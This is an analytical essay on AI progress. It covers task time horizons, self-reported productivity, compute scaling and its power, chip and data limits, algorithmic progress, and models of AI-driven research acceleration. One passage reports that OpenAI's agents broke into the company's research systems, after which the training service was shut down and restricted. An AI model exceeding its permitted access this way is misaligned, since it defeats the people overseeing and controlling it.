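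Researchers who want to know what the model can do should leave out impossible requests, but employers who want to know how often delegated work will come back finished should include them, because staff will go on making unclear requests. A good employee would notice that a request was unclear and ask about it, a skill that tests with clear instructions hardly measure.

The 50% horizons are closer together. Fitting METR's S-shaped curve to OpenAI's two October success rates gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. METR's 27-hour record for public models is about 12 times as long.

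Much of the remaining gap could come from differences in whose time is used to define task length. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. The difference between contractors and maintainers on METR's own software was about that large. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who knows the code, a 16-minute task there could take two hours and 40 minutes on METR's scale, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold. But OpenAI's September report defines task length only as the time a human would take. If the classifier estimated times for an ordinary programmer, the correction doesn't apply.

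### Whether the gap matters if both lines rise

If the gap between test results and real work stayed the same size, even a large gap would only delay gains on real work. Naam concedes that under exponential growth a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings. A 33-fold gap is about five. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, performance on real work would match today's test results in about 18 months.

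Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than the test trend predicts. OpenAI's published success rates partly support this. In October its agents succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, compared with 23% of tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could manage at a similar success rate more than doubled in seven months. The fitted curve puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a 2.6-fold increase. METR's trend predicts a nearly fourfold increase over the same period.

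At 80%, the same curve gives only a small increase, from about 13 minutes to 16. That estimate is rough because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those used to fit it, but it agrees with Naam. Agents at OpenAI seem to be getting better at long tasks much faster than they are becoming dependable on short ones.

In METR's tests, reliability lagged for a few months and then improved. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 set a record for the length of tasks a model could complete with 50% success, but at 80% success its limit was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A few months later, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours at 80%. Reliability on real work might catch up in the same way, but unclear requests and broken tools could hold it back, and a better model would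 fix only some of those problems.

June to October is also a short and unusual period. In July, after its agents had broken into its research systems, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and restored it with significant new restrictions, which may have made some tasks harder for agents. Naam's figures are a good guide to how much work an employer can accept without checking it, but four months of data from one company can't show that performance on real work will keep falling further behind performance on tests.

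### Work that depends on judgement

A judge who grants bail may wait months to learn whether the defendant comes back to court, and never learns what the people kept in jail would have done. Many of the decisions that matter most to law and ethics also call for judgement and bring feedback late or not at all, and models have been trained least on this kind of work.

Models did poorly on the judgement tasks that Kinniment and colleagues included in November, and METR's staff reportedly found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful. But Newsroom America also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The two results are hard to reconcile unless designs that METR's staff wouldn't use can still clear its bar.

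So models are improving at this kind of work too, from a lower level. The rate is unclear, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to stay difficult to establish. METR's researchers had to score the test designs themselves, which takes far longer than having software mark a program.

Choosing what to try can be hard even when feedback is quick. Volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project, compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and they time their runs to see whether a change has worked. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared the volunteers with AI agents in July 2026. The volunteers needed about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, and they spent most of that time on ideas that failed. METR gave each of six models up to $10,000 to improve on an already fast version.

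GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. METR used these results to estimate the budget at which agents and people do equally well, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. Above that budget, people were better value. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were not very original. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 have since had successors, so the break-even budget is probably higher now.

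### Surveys, productivity and profits

Success rates for single tasks don't measure how much more a person gets done in a month. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. Speed and value can differ because AI makes some low-value work quick enough to be worth doing. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed one.

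On one of the questions about value, the median answer rose from 1.3 times for March 2025 to 2 times for March 2026, so respondents felt that AI had become much more useful within a year. There are good reasons to doubt the size of this gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who like AI may have been more likely to reply. In METR's early-2025 experiment, the programmers who thought AI was speeding them up overestimated its effect by 40 percentage points. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating.

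National statistics avoid the problem of self-report. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. This is strong evidence against an economy-wide surge in productivity so far, but weak evidence about how much AI helps the people who use it most. If workers who produce 2% of national output raised the value of their output by half in a year, national productivity would rise by only 1%, and ordinary changes in investment or hiring could easily hide that.

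Profits are a harder test, because a company has to turn better work into money. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. A company can gain from AI and show no extra profit if competition forces it to pass the savings on to its customers. The survey would also count a company the same in both years if its gain grew from $10,000 to $10 million. The unchanged share suggests that better models had not yet brought benefits to more companies, but it doesn't show that the benefits stayed small where they existed.

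## Computing power, data and their physical limits

Step 2 of the argument is that whatever produced the recent gains will keep working, or something else will replace it. The best-documented cause is computing power. Developers have used far more of it with each generation of models, and researchers have found a fairly exact rule for how much models improve as it increases.

### What extra compute buys

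A neural network holds what it has learned in its parameters, the adjustable strengths of its connections. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its training compute is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the 4 × 10^25 that Epoch AI reports. Developers get the most from a given amount of compute with about 20 tokens per parameter, so a hundred times the compute calls for a model ten times as large and ten times as much data.

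A scaling law relates compute to loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text. The usual form is a power law:

L(C) = E + kC^(−α)

E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The constants k and α come from fitting the curve to finished training runs, and 0.15 is a realistic α for language models. At that value, ten times the compute multiplies the removable part of the loss by 10^(−0.15), or 0.71. A removable loss of 0.40 falls to 0.28, and another tenfold increase brings it to 0.20. Each halving therefore takes about a hundred times the compute, so reducing the removable loss at a steady rate requires compute to grow exponentially.

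According to Bengio and colleagues, scaling laws have held across six orders of magnitude of model size. But they are patterns in past results and could break down at larger scales. They also predict a technical measure rather than usefulness. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 although its technical gains were in line with the scaling laws.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, looked for a similar rule for time horizons. They compared small and large models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because each family's developers had used nearly the same methods at every size. Time horizons rose roughly as compute to the power 0.45, so doubling the horizon through compute alone would take about 4.6 times as much compute. The fit was good over four orders of magnitude, though there was some sign of flattening at the top.

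### Fourfold growth a year

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, doubling about every six months. By comparison, mobile phone adoption doubled every year at its fastest. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth rate for frontier language models since 2020 at fivefold a year.

Most of this growth comes from spending. The cost of a frontier run has risen about 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance each year. Together these give roughly fivefold growth a year. Part of the extra money has paid for longer runs, whose length has grown 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, when they reach about nine months. A developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with better chips and methods.

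Training compute has grown more slowly for the best models than for the largest training runs. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). This was because the new reinforcement learning for reasoning models improved performance at very little cost. As a rough illustration, a developer could spend $2 million on it and cut pretraining from $200 million to $20 million without losing performance. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 but probably used less training compute. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used under 10^26 FLOP, according to Kaplan's figures reported by IT之家.

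Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes arguments that the pause in building much larger models has two temporary causes: data centres take time to build, and developers have found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. The gains from these methods, which developers apply after pretraining, have a limit. By one estimate, developers could expand this later training tenfold every four months, but that pace has to end once it uses as much compute as pretraining.

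The size of the final run is also a poor measure of how much compute goes into a model, because developers run many experiments first. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one calculation that final runs take a tenth of a company's research compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute for all purposes grew from the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. It grew fourfold a year while the company's published models seemed to show a pause.

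### Four limits to 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether fourfold growth could continue until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by then.

| Constraint | What is scarce | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Electricity that one developer can secure | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | Advanced packaging and fast memory | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
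| Data | Text, images and video worth training on | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Time, because some steps must happen in order | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Together, these limits allow a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. That is 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, about the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Power is likely to run short first, followed by chips.

Llama 3.1 trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, needed 1.7 kilowatts, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, simpler arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama 3.1's, or 6 gigawatts. All US data centres together were using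 about 20 gigawatts on average.

A single campus could perhaps get 1 to 5 gigawatts of power, and a training run spread over several regions might get 2 to 45. Money alone cannot raise these limits quickly. Companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but transmission lines take about ten, and new US power plants have recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection.

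The shortage in chip production is in the later stages of manufacturing. Factories have enough capacity to make the processors, and AI chips for data centres used only a small part of it in 2024. But each processor must also be packaged with high-bandwidth memory, and suppliers of both the memory and the packaging were struggling to expand. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need the equivalent of nearly 20 million H100s. One developer might get a fifth of the world's supply, so the total supply would have to be equivalent to about 100 million H100s.

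Latency is a more distant limit, and extra chips cannot remove it. Training software works through data in batches and adjusts the parameters after each one. Many chips can share a batch, but the network's layers have to run one after another, and each takes about 110 microseconds per batch for calculation and communication. A hypothetical model with 1,000 layers would need at least 0.11 seconds per batch, so a nine-month training run could process about 210 million batches. If each batch held 60 million tokens, the speculated batch size for GPT-4, and the model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the largest possible run would use about 5 × 10^31 FLOP. Larger batches would raise this limit, but past a certain size they add very little to what the model learns.

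### Whether the data will run out

A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs about 820 trillion tokens under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text once duplicates are removed, with a range from 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion depending on what counts. The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* reports that training sets had been growing 2.7-fold a year. At that pace, they would use up all 500 trillion tokens in about three and a half years.

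Bengio and colleagues put the supply of high-quality public text at only about 10 trillion tokens, which means developers have used more or less all of it. Quality explains much of the gap between the two estimates. FineWeb, a public training set, excludes about 85% of the text collected for it. But developers can train on good text several times, and Epoch AI's upper estimate for 2030 assumes ten passes.

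Images and video could add roughly 400 trillion tokens, assuming a picture or a second of video is worth 22 tokens. That estimate is very uncertain, and so is the benefit of training on them, since hours of street footage may teach a model a lot about traffic but almost nothing about contract law.

The other option is synthetic data, which models generate themselves. It works best where checking an answer is easier than producing one. A model can write a thousand versions of a program, software can test them all, and the developer can train the next model on the versions that pass. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also avoids the shortage, because it needs more problems and reliable ways to check the answers rather than more human text.

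Synthetic data can make up for a shortage of text, but generating it takes more compute. Epoch AI estimated that generating good enough data for a model would take about as much compute as training it, doubling the total. If available compute grows fourfold a year, this would delay the model by six months. Data generation has taken a much larger share of compute before, when DeepMind used about 100 times as much on simulated games as on training its Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero.

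Training models on the output of earlier models risks model collapse, in which errors build up. Automatic checks can prevent much of this in mathematics and programming, but they are weak or missing in strategic planning and creative writing. A shortage of data is therefore unlikely to stop progress on work that software can check, but it could well slow progress on work that depends on judgement.

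### The 2030 estimate against later data

*AI in 2030*, a 2025 study that Google DeepMind commissioned, largely agreed with the 2024 analysis. It projected that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of the study, on hardware costing about $200 billion. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's records is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A thousand times that is 5 × 10^29 FLOP, somewhat above the 2024 estimate.

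Training compute would have to grow 400-fold from Grok 4's level to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030, or threefold a year. If no training run since Grok 4 has used more compute, it would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year over the remaining four years, which is still within the recent trend.

Chip production is ahead of the pace required in the 2024 analysis. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, two thirds of them in that year. The combined computing power of the chips sold each year has been growing 2.5-fold annually. If that continues, the world total will pass 100 million H100 equivalents in 2027, three years earlier than required.

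No single site is yet large enough for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips, enough for a run of about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, but Meta's planned Hyperion site would have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028, compared with about 5 million if that trend continued. Developers can make up the difference by training across several sites. The sites need to exchange results only once per batch, and Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra this way. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030 therefore still looks feasible, if developers still want runs that large and can get enough electricity.

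### Ten more years at the same pace

If training compute grows fourfold each year for ten years, it increases by a factor of 4^10, or about a million. Better chips would supply part of that increase. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, it buys 29 times as much after ten years, so spending per run would still have to rise 36,000-fold. Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train, so the equivalent run a decade later would cost $18 trillion.

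The result depends on how fast chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has recently grown 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Nearly all of that growth came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An estimate based on a longer record is 35% a year.

| Yearly gain in compute per dollar | Gain over ten years | Rise in spending per run | Cost of one run |
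|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 20-fold | 52,000-fold | $26 trillion |
| 40% | 29-fold | 36,000-fold | $18 trillion |
| 49% | 54-fold | 19,000-fold | $10 trillion |

World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so a single training run would take between a tenth and a quarter of it. Ordinary economic growth would add only about a third to world output in that time. The run would cost about $90 trillion at the fivefold growth of recent years, even with the faster improvement in chips. The only obvious way around this limit is for AI itself to make the economy grow much faster, which some economic models predict if machines replace most human labour.

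Growth in training compute would slow well before anyone spent such sums. If compute per run kept growing fourfold a year and hardware improved at its current rate, a run would cost $1 trillion, nearly 1% of world output, in under eight years. If spending then rose only as fast as the economy, compute per run would grow about 1.5-fold a year. By Whitfill and colleagues' rule, that growth would lengthen time horizons by about 20% a year, compared with nearly 90% at fourfold growth.

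The slowdown could come sooner, because the leading companies have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of the total at the end of 2025. In an illustration from Epoch AI, they start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, which gives them about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as chip production. Continued fourfold growth would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from a level approaching $1 trillion in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the five largest cloud companies were on course, by the end of 2026, to spend more on capital investment than their operations brought in.

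### Longer construction times

Larger projects also take longer. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that this would slow the growth of compute even if investors stayed willing to pay. Investors can't be sure that a thousandfold expansion would earn back its cost, so they are likely to expand in smaller steps and check the returns from each before paying for the next. Each step takes longer than the last. Renting up to $30 million of computing takes almost no time, buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about six months, and building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. A $300 billion expansion requires new chip factories, which take four to five years to build.

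Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait, although the same article also gives eight months as an estimate and four as a possibility. At a year per tenfold increase, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

So far, the companies' spending shows no such slowdown. The 2025 argument started from 2.2-fold annual growth in OpenAI's compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put the growth in compute spending in November 2026 at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Some of this growth required no new construction. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's existing Colossus 1 data centre.

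That method works only while other companies have chips to give up, so it postpones the problem. Gigawatt-scale data centres now take about two years to build, in line with the 2025 estimates. Growth in new computing capacity worldwide has fallen from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

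### What slower compute would do to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues built a model to estimate how much such a slowdown would matter. It has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon and C is training compute. A measures how good the algorithms are, so A × C is effective compute, the amount of compute older methods would need to get the same result. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. In the second equation, which describes how fast algorithms improve, E is the compute researchers use for experiments, λ sets how much that compute helps, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out.

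The second equation eventually makes the growth rate of A proportional to the growth rate of E. The researchers also assume that training and experiments each use a constant share of total research compute. Because total research compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, F must be a power law, and the growth rate of time horizons must be proportional to that of compute. This means that if compute takes twice as long to double, time horizons will also take twice as long to double.

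They then applied OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, and assumed that growth would then continue at the 2029–30 rate. Under these assumptions, models would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay for 80% reliability would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

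The model's most important assumption is that only compute for experiments limits progress in algorithms, so extra researchers, human or artificial, make no difference. This rules out a software-only feedback loop, in which AI systems improve AI research methods and the resulting better systems improve them further, without more chips.

The researchers tested a version that includes human staff. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same equation, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, the effective research workforce would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year to cancel the slowdown. No company could hire people that fast, but a company might be able to run enough AI systems instead.

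Another test allowed for the flattening in the Llama and Qwen results. If each increase in compute yields a slightly smaller gain than the one before, the delays get longer, and the one for reaching a week-long horizon at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven.

The model fits events since 2025 badly. The growth rate of METR's time horizons has nearly doubled, which in the model would require compute growth to jump from fourfold to about fifteenfold a year. Compute growth has not risen nearly that much. METR also changed its tasks, which may explain some of the mismatch. But if horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the 50%-reliability horizon of the best public AI systems would rise from 27 hours to a working month (about 167 hours) in the autumn of 2027. That is about two years earlier than the model's forecast for the case where compute growth doesn't slow.

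Slower growth in compute would probably still slow progress, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. The model's estimate of a seven-year delay is much less reliable, because it assumes a fixed relationship between compute and time horizons that has already failed to predict one large change of pace.

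## Better algorithms and AI's part in finding them

Slower growth in computing power would matter less if researchers could get more out of existing chips. They have done so for years by improving network designs, training methods and choices of data. The field calls all of this algorithmic progress, although it includes more than algorithms. AI systems now do a growing share of this research, so algorithmic progress affects how fast capabilities rise as well as whether they keep rising.

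### What compute does not explain

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they infer it from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If one model reaches a benchmark score with 10^25 FLOP and another reaches the same score a year later with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the second needed a fifth of the compute, so algorithms have improved fivefold.

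Usually the newer model also scores higher, so the comparison requires an estimate of how much extra compute would raise the score by the same amount. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) bases its estimate on Epoch AI's data, in which ten times the compute adds about 15 points on the capabilities index. If a new model uses as much compute as an old one but scores seven points more, its better methods raised the score about as much as tripling the compute would have.

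Economists measure technology's contribution to growth in much the same way, by subtracting the growth that extra workers and machines explain and crediting technology with the rest. But the remainder also includes the analysts' errors. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the training compute of Claude models have typically been too high. An analyst who thinks a model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP when it took 10^26 will credit compute with a fivefold gain that came from better methods.

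Published estimates vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues collect the others in this table.

| What the estimate covers | Gain in one year | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 8-fold |
| Pretraining of frontier-sized models | 2.5-fold | 100-fold |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 240-fold |
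| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 530-fold |
| Scores on many benchmarks, late 2025 estimate | 6-fold | 7,800-fold |
| All stages of training, early 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 100,000-fold |

The estimates for pretraining are lower partly because they leave out reinforcement learning, which produced much of the recent improvement. But even the two estimates for all stages of training differ almost 200-fold over five years. Every estimate of recent progress depends on uncertain compute figures for models released since 2024.

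### Gains that need large training runs

A compute limit would slow algorithmic progress too if the gains from better methods appear only in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the inventions responsible. They found that most of the gains depend on scale, even though most of the individual improvements they tested help about as much at any size.

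The researchers took a small modern model, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute each altered version needed to predict text equally well. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an older design. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. According to other research, inventions they didn't test added less than another tenfold, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

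Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the rest to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. One was the move from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, to the transformer, the 2017 network design behind nearly all current language models. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest standard of prediction and a twenty-ninth to reach a more demanding one. The researchers extrapolate that it would need a seventy-seventh at the compute levels of 2017. The other change came in 2022, when developers learned that they had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on, a mistake that wasted more compute as training runs grew. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of the gains that the researchers could reconstruct.

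These results rest on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 has about 14,000 times as many. Still, the experiments show a problem with the usual measurements, because the amount of progress they find depends on which older model is the baseline. If nobody had invented anything after 2017 and developers had simply trained ever larger transformers, each year's model would look more efficient than the last when compared with an LSTM of the same size, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but there would be no progress relative to the first transformer.

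Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this dependence as a formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose capability depends on training compute, T, and the quality of the algorithms, A, and that T is 10. Raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until T also grows. If AI development worked like this, a great advance in methods could go unused for years while companies built the power stations needed for more compute.

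The same researchers also suggest a more hopeful reading of the evidence. Developers may have found methods suited to larger training runs because they expected them. If compute stopped growing, developers would have a much stronger reason to look for improvements that work at a fixed size. We can't tell from the historical record how many such improvements exist, because hardly anyone has needed them.

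### Better models with little more compute

Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that there are quite a few better algorithms to find. Kaplan states that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Some of the 2026 Claude models that advanced the frontier took under 10^26 FLOP to train. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 in 2023, so these models used at most about five times as much. If training compute had grown fourfold each year, they would have used 64 times as much.

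Kaplan's comparison of pretraining loss with index scores shows that some of the gains came without much improvement in pretraining loss. IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's o3 predicts text hardly better than GPT-4o, yet it scores 149, 22 points more. At 15 points for every tenfold increase in compute, a 22-point gain would take about thirty times the compute. That conversion is rough, because Anthropic's index is not identical to Epoch AI's. Some of the gain also came from compute used for reinforcement learning and long written reasoning, neither of which changes the pretraining loss.

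Gundlach and colleagues could still be right about pretraining before 2023, and a run of nearly 10^26 FLOP is already large enough to get most of the benefit of methods that need scale. But Kaplan's figures are evidence against the stronger view that progress stops unless the final training run keeps growing.

Developers still need chips to find better algorithms. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A shortage of chips would therefore slow the search for better methods even if developers never wanted a larger model.

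### A model of the feedback loop

Economists have a standard way to describe how research builds on itself. Applied to AI, it is the equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for algorithms, with research effort of every kind in place of compute for experiments:

g = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here g is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency A, and R is research effort, which combines people, AI systems and the computing they use. The constant θ sets the overall pace. As before, λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps, and β (beta) measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas. λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work.

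If R stays the same, growth fades, because A keeps rising and each new idea takes more work. Steady progress then requires steadily more research. Most technologies have followed this pattern, from farming to computer chips, and companies kept progress going by hiring more scientists.

AI could change this by supplying the effort itself. Suppose better algorithms produce AI researchers in direct proportion, so that R = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation gives

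g = θ × k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as A rises. If λ is smaller, growth slows despite the artificial researchers. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, every tenfold improvement in algorithms makes growth about 1.6 times as fast. If the first tenfold improvement took 24 months, the second would take 15 and the third less than 10. With the two values swapped, the times would be 24, 38 and 60 months.

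In the accelerating case, the intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about five and a half years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical result, in which capability becomes infinite on a definite date. No physical system can reach infinite capability, so λ and β must change before then. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for a weaker condition, in which AI systems are enough to make progress speed up without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

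Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether AI development meets that condition. Over long periods of steady growth, the ratio of λ to β equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so the ratio is 1. Progress would then keep accelerating on its own if each extra point on the capabilities index raised research effort by more than about 15%.

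They estimate that the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. Under these assumptions, doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises research effort by only about half. The engineers probably also overstated their gain, which would make the feedback loop even weaker.

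But the 15% threshold is sensitive to the disputed estimates of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and effort still triples, the ratio of λ to β rises to about 1.6 and the threshold falls to roughly 9%, the same as the estimated current return. At tenfold it falls to 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself. Research effort may also be growing faster than assumed, which would push the threshold back up. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration isn't happening yet, though their numbers are also consistent with one. They add that each point on the index seems to be worth more than it used to be.

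### Work that AI cannot speed up

The calculation so far treats research as a single kind of work. In practice AI may write code very quickly and do little to shorten a training run that takes three weeks. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If half of research stays at its old pace, AI can at most double the speed of the whole. Speeding up the other half eightfold makes research 1.8 times as fast overall, and a hundredfold speedup raises that only to 1.98 times.

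In the growth model, doubling R raises the growth rate only temporarily. As A continues to rise, new ideas get harder to find, and the growth rate falls again. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. A growth spurt can also happen when AI improves only one part of a system. For example, if a program keeps chips doing useful work half the time, no AI can more than double its efficiency by rewriting it.

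Outsiders can't easily tell how tight these limits are in practice. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code as they did before 2026. In a July note published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa works out what that implies for research as a whole. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, code output could at most have doubled, because the other work would have held it back. It rose eightfold, so researchers must now use more code for each unit of other work. Under a common but looser assumption, that more of one input can partly make up for less of another, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research.

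The conclusion fails if much of the extra code is of little use. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025, but models are known for writing long programs. One reader objected that code that is easy to produce lets a team test more ideas without finding good ones any more often. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR also disagree with the analysis.

The objection about good ideas is the most important, because many people expect AI to be worst at choosing what to try. There is some evidence that AI is improving at this. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of research decisions by people and by Claude. Models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. However, making a decision within a project that somebody has already set up is easier than deciding which project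 to start.

The loop could also run at full strength while AI improves much more slowly at most other work. To improve algorithms, an AI system mainly needs to be good at programming and at optimising things that software can measure. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow capabilities from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy, and consider an acceleration in the narrow ones more likely in the near term. Mathematics and software might then advance extremely fast while systems that advise on child custody or the treatment of rare diseases improve at about the same pace as before.

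### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic is the most direct test so far of whether the loop has begun to work. METR staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, records of code and of spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff, according to thezvi, and submitted a full report of around 100 pages.

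METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had previously published because METR included new models that the company had not released. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

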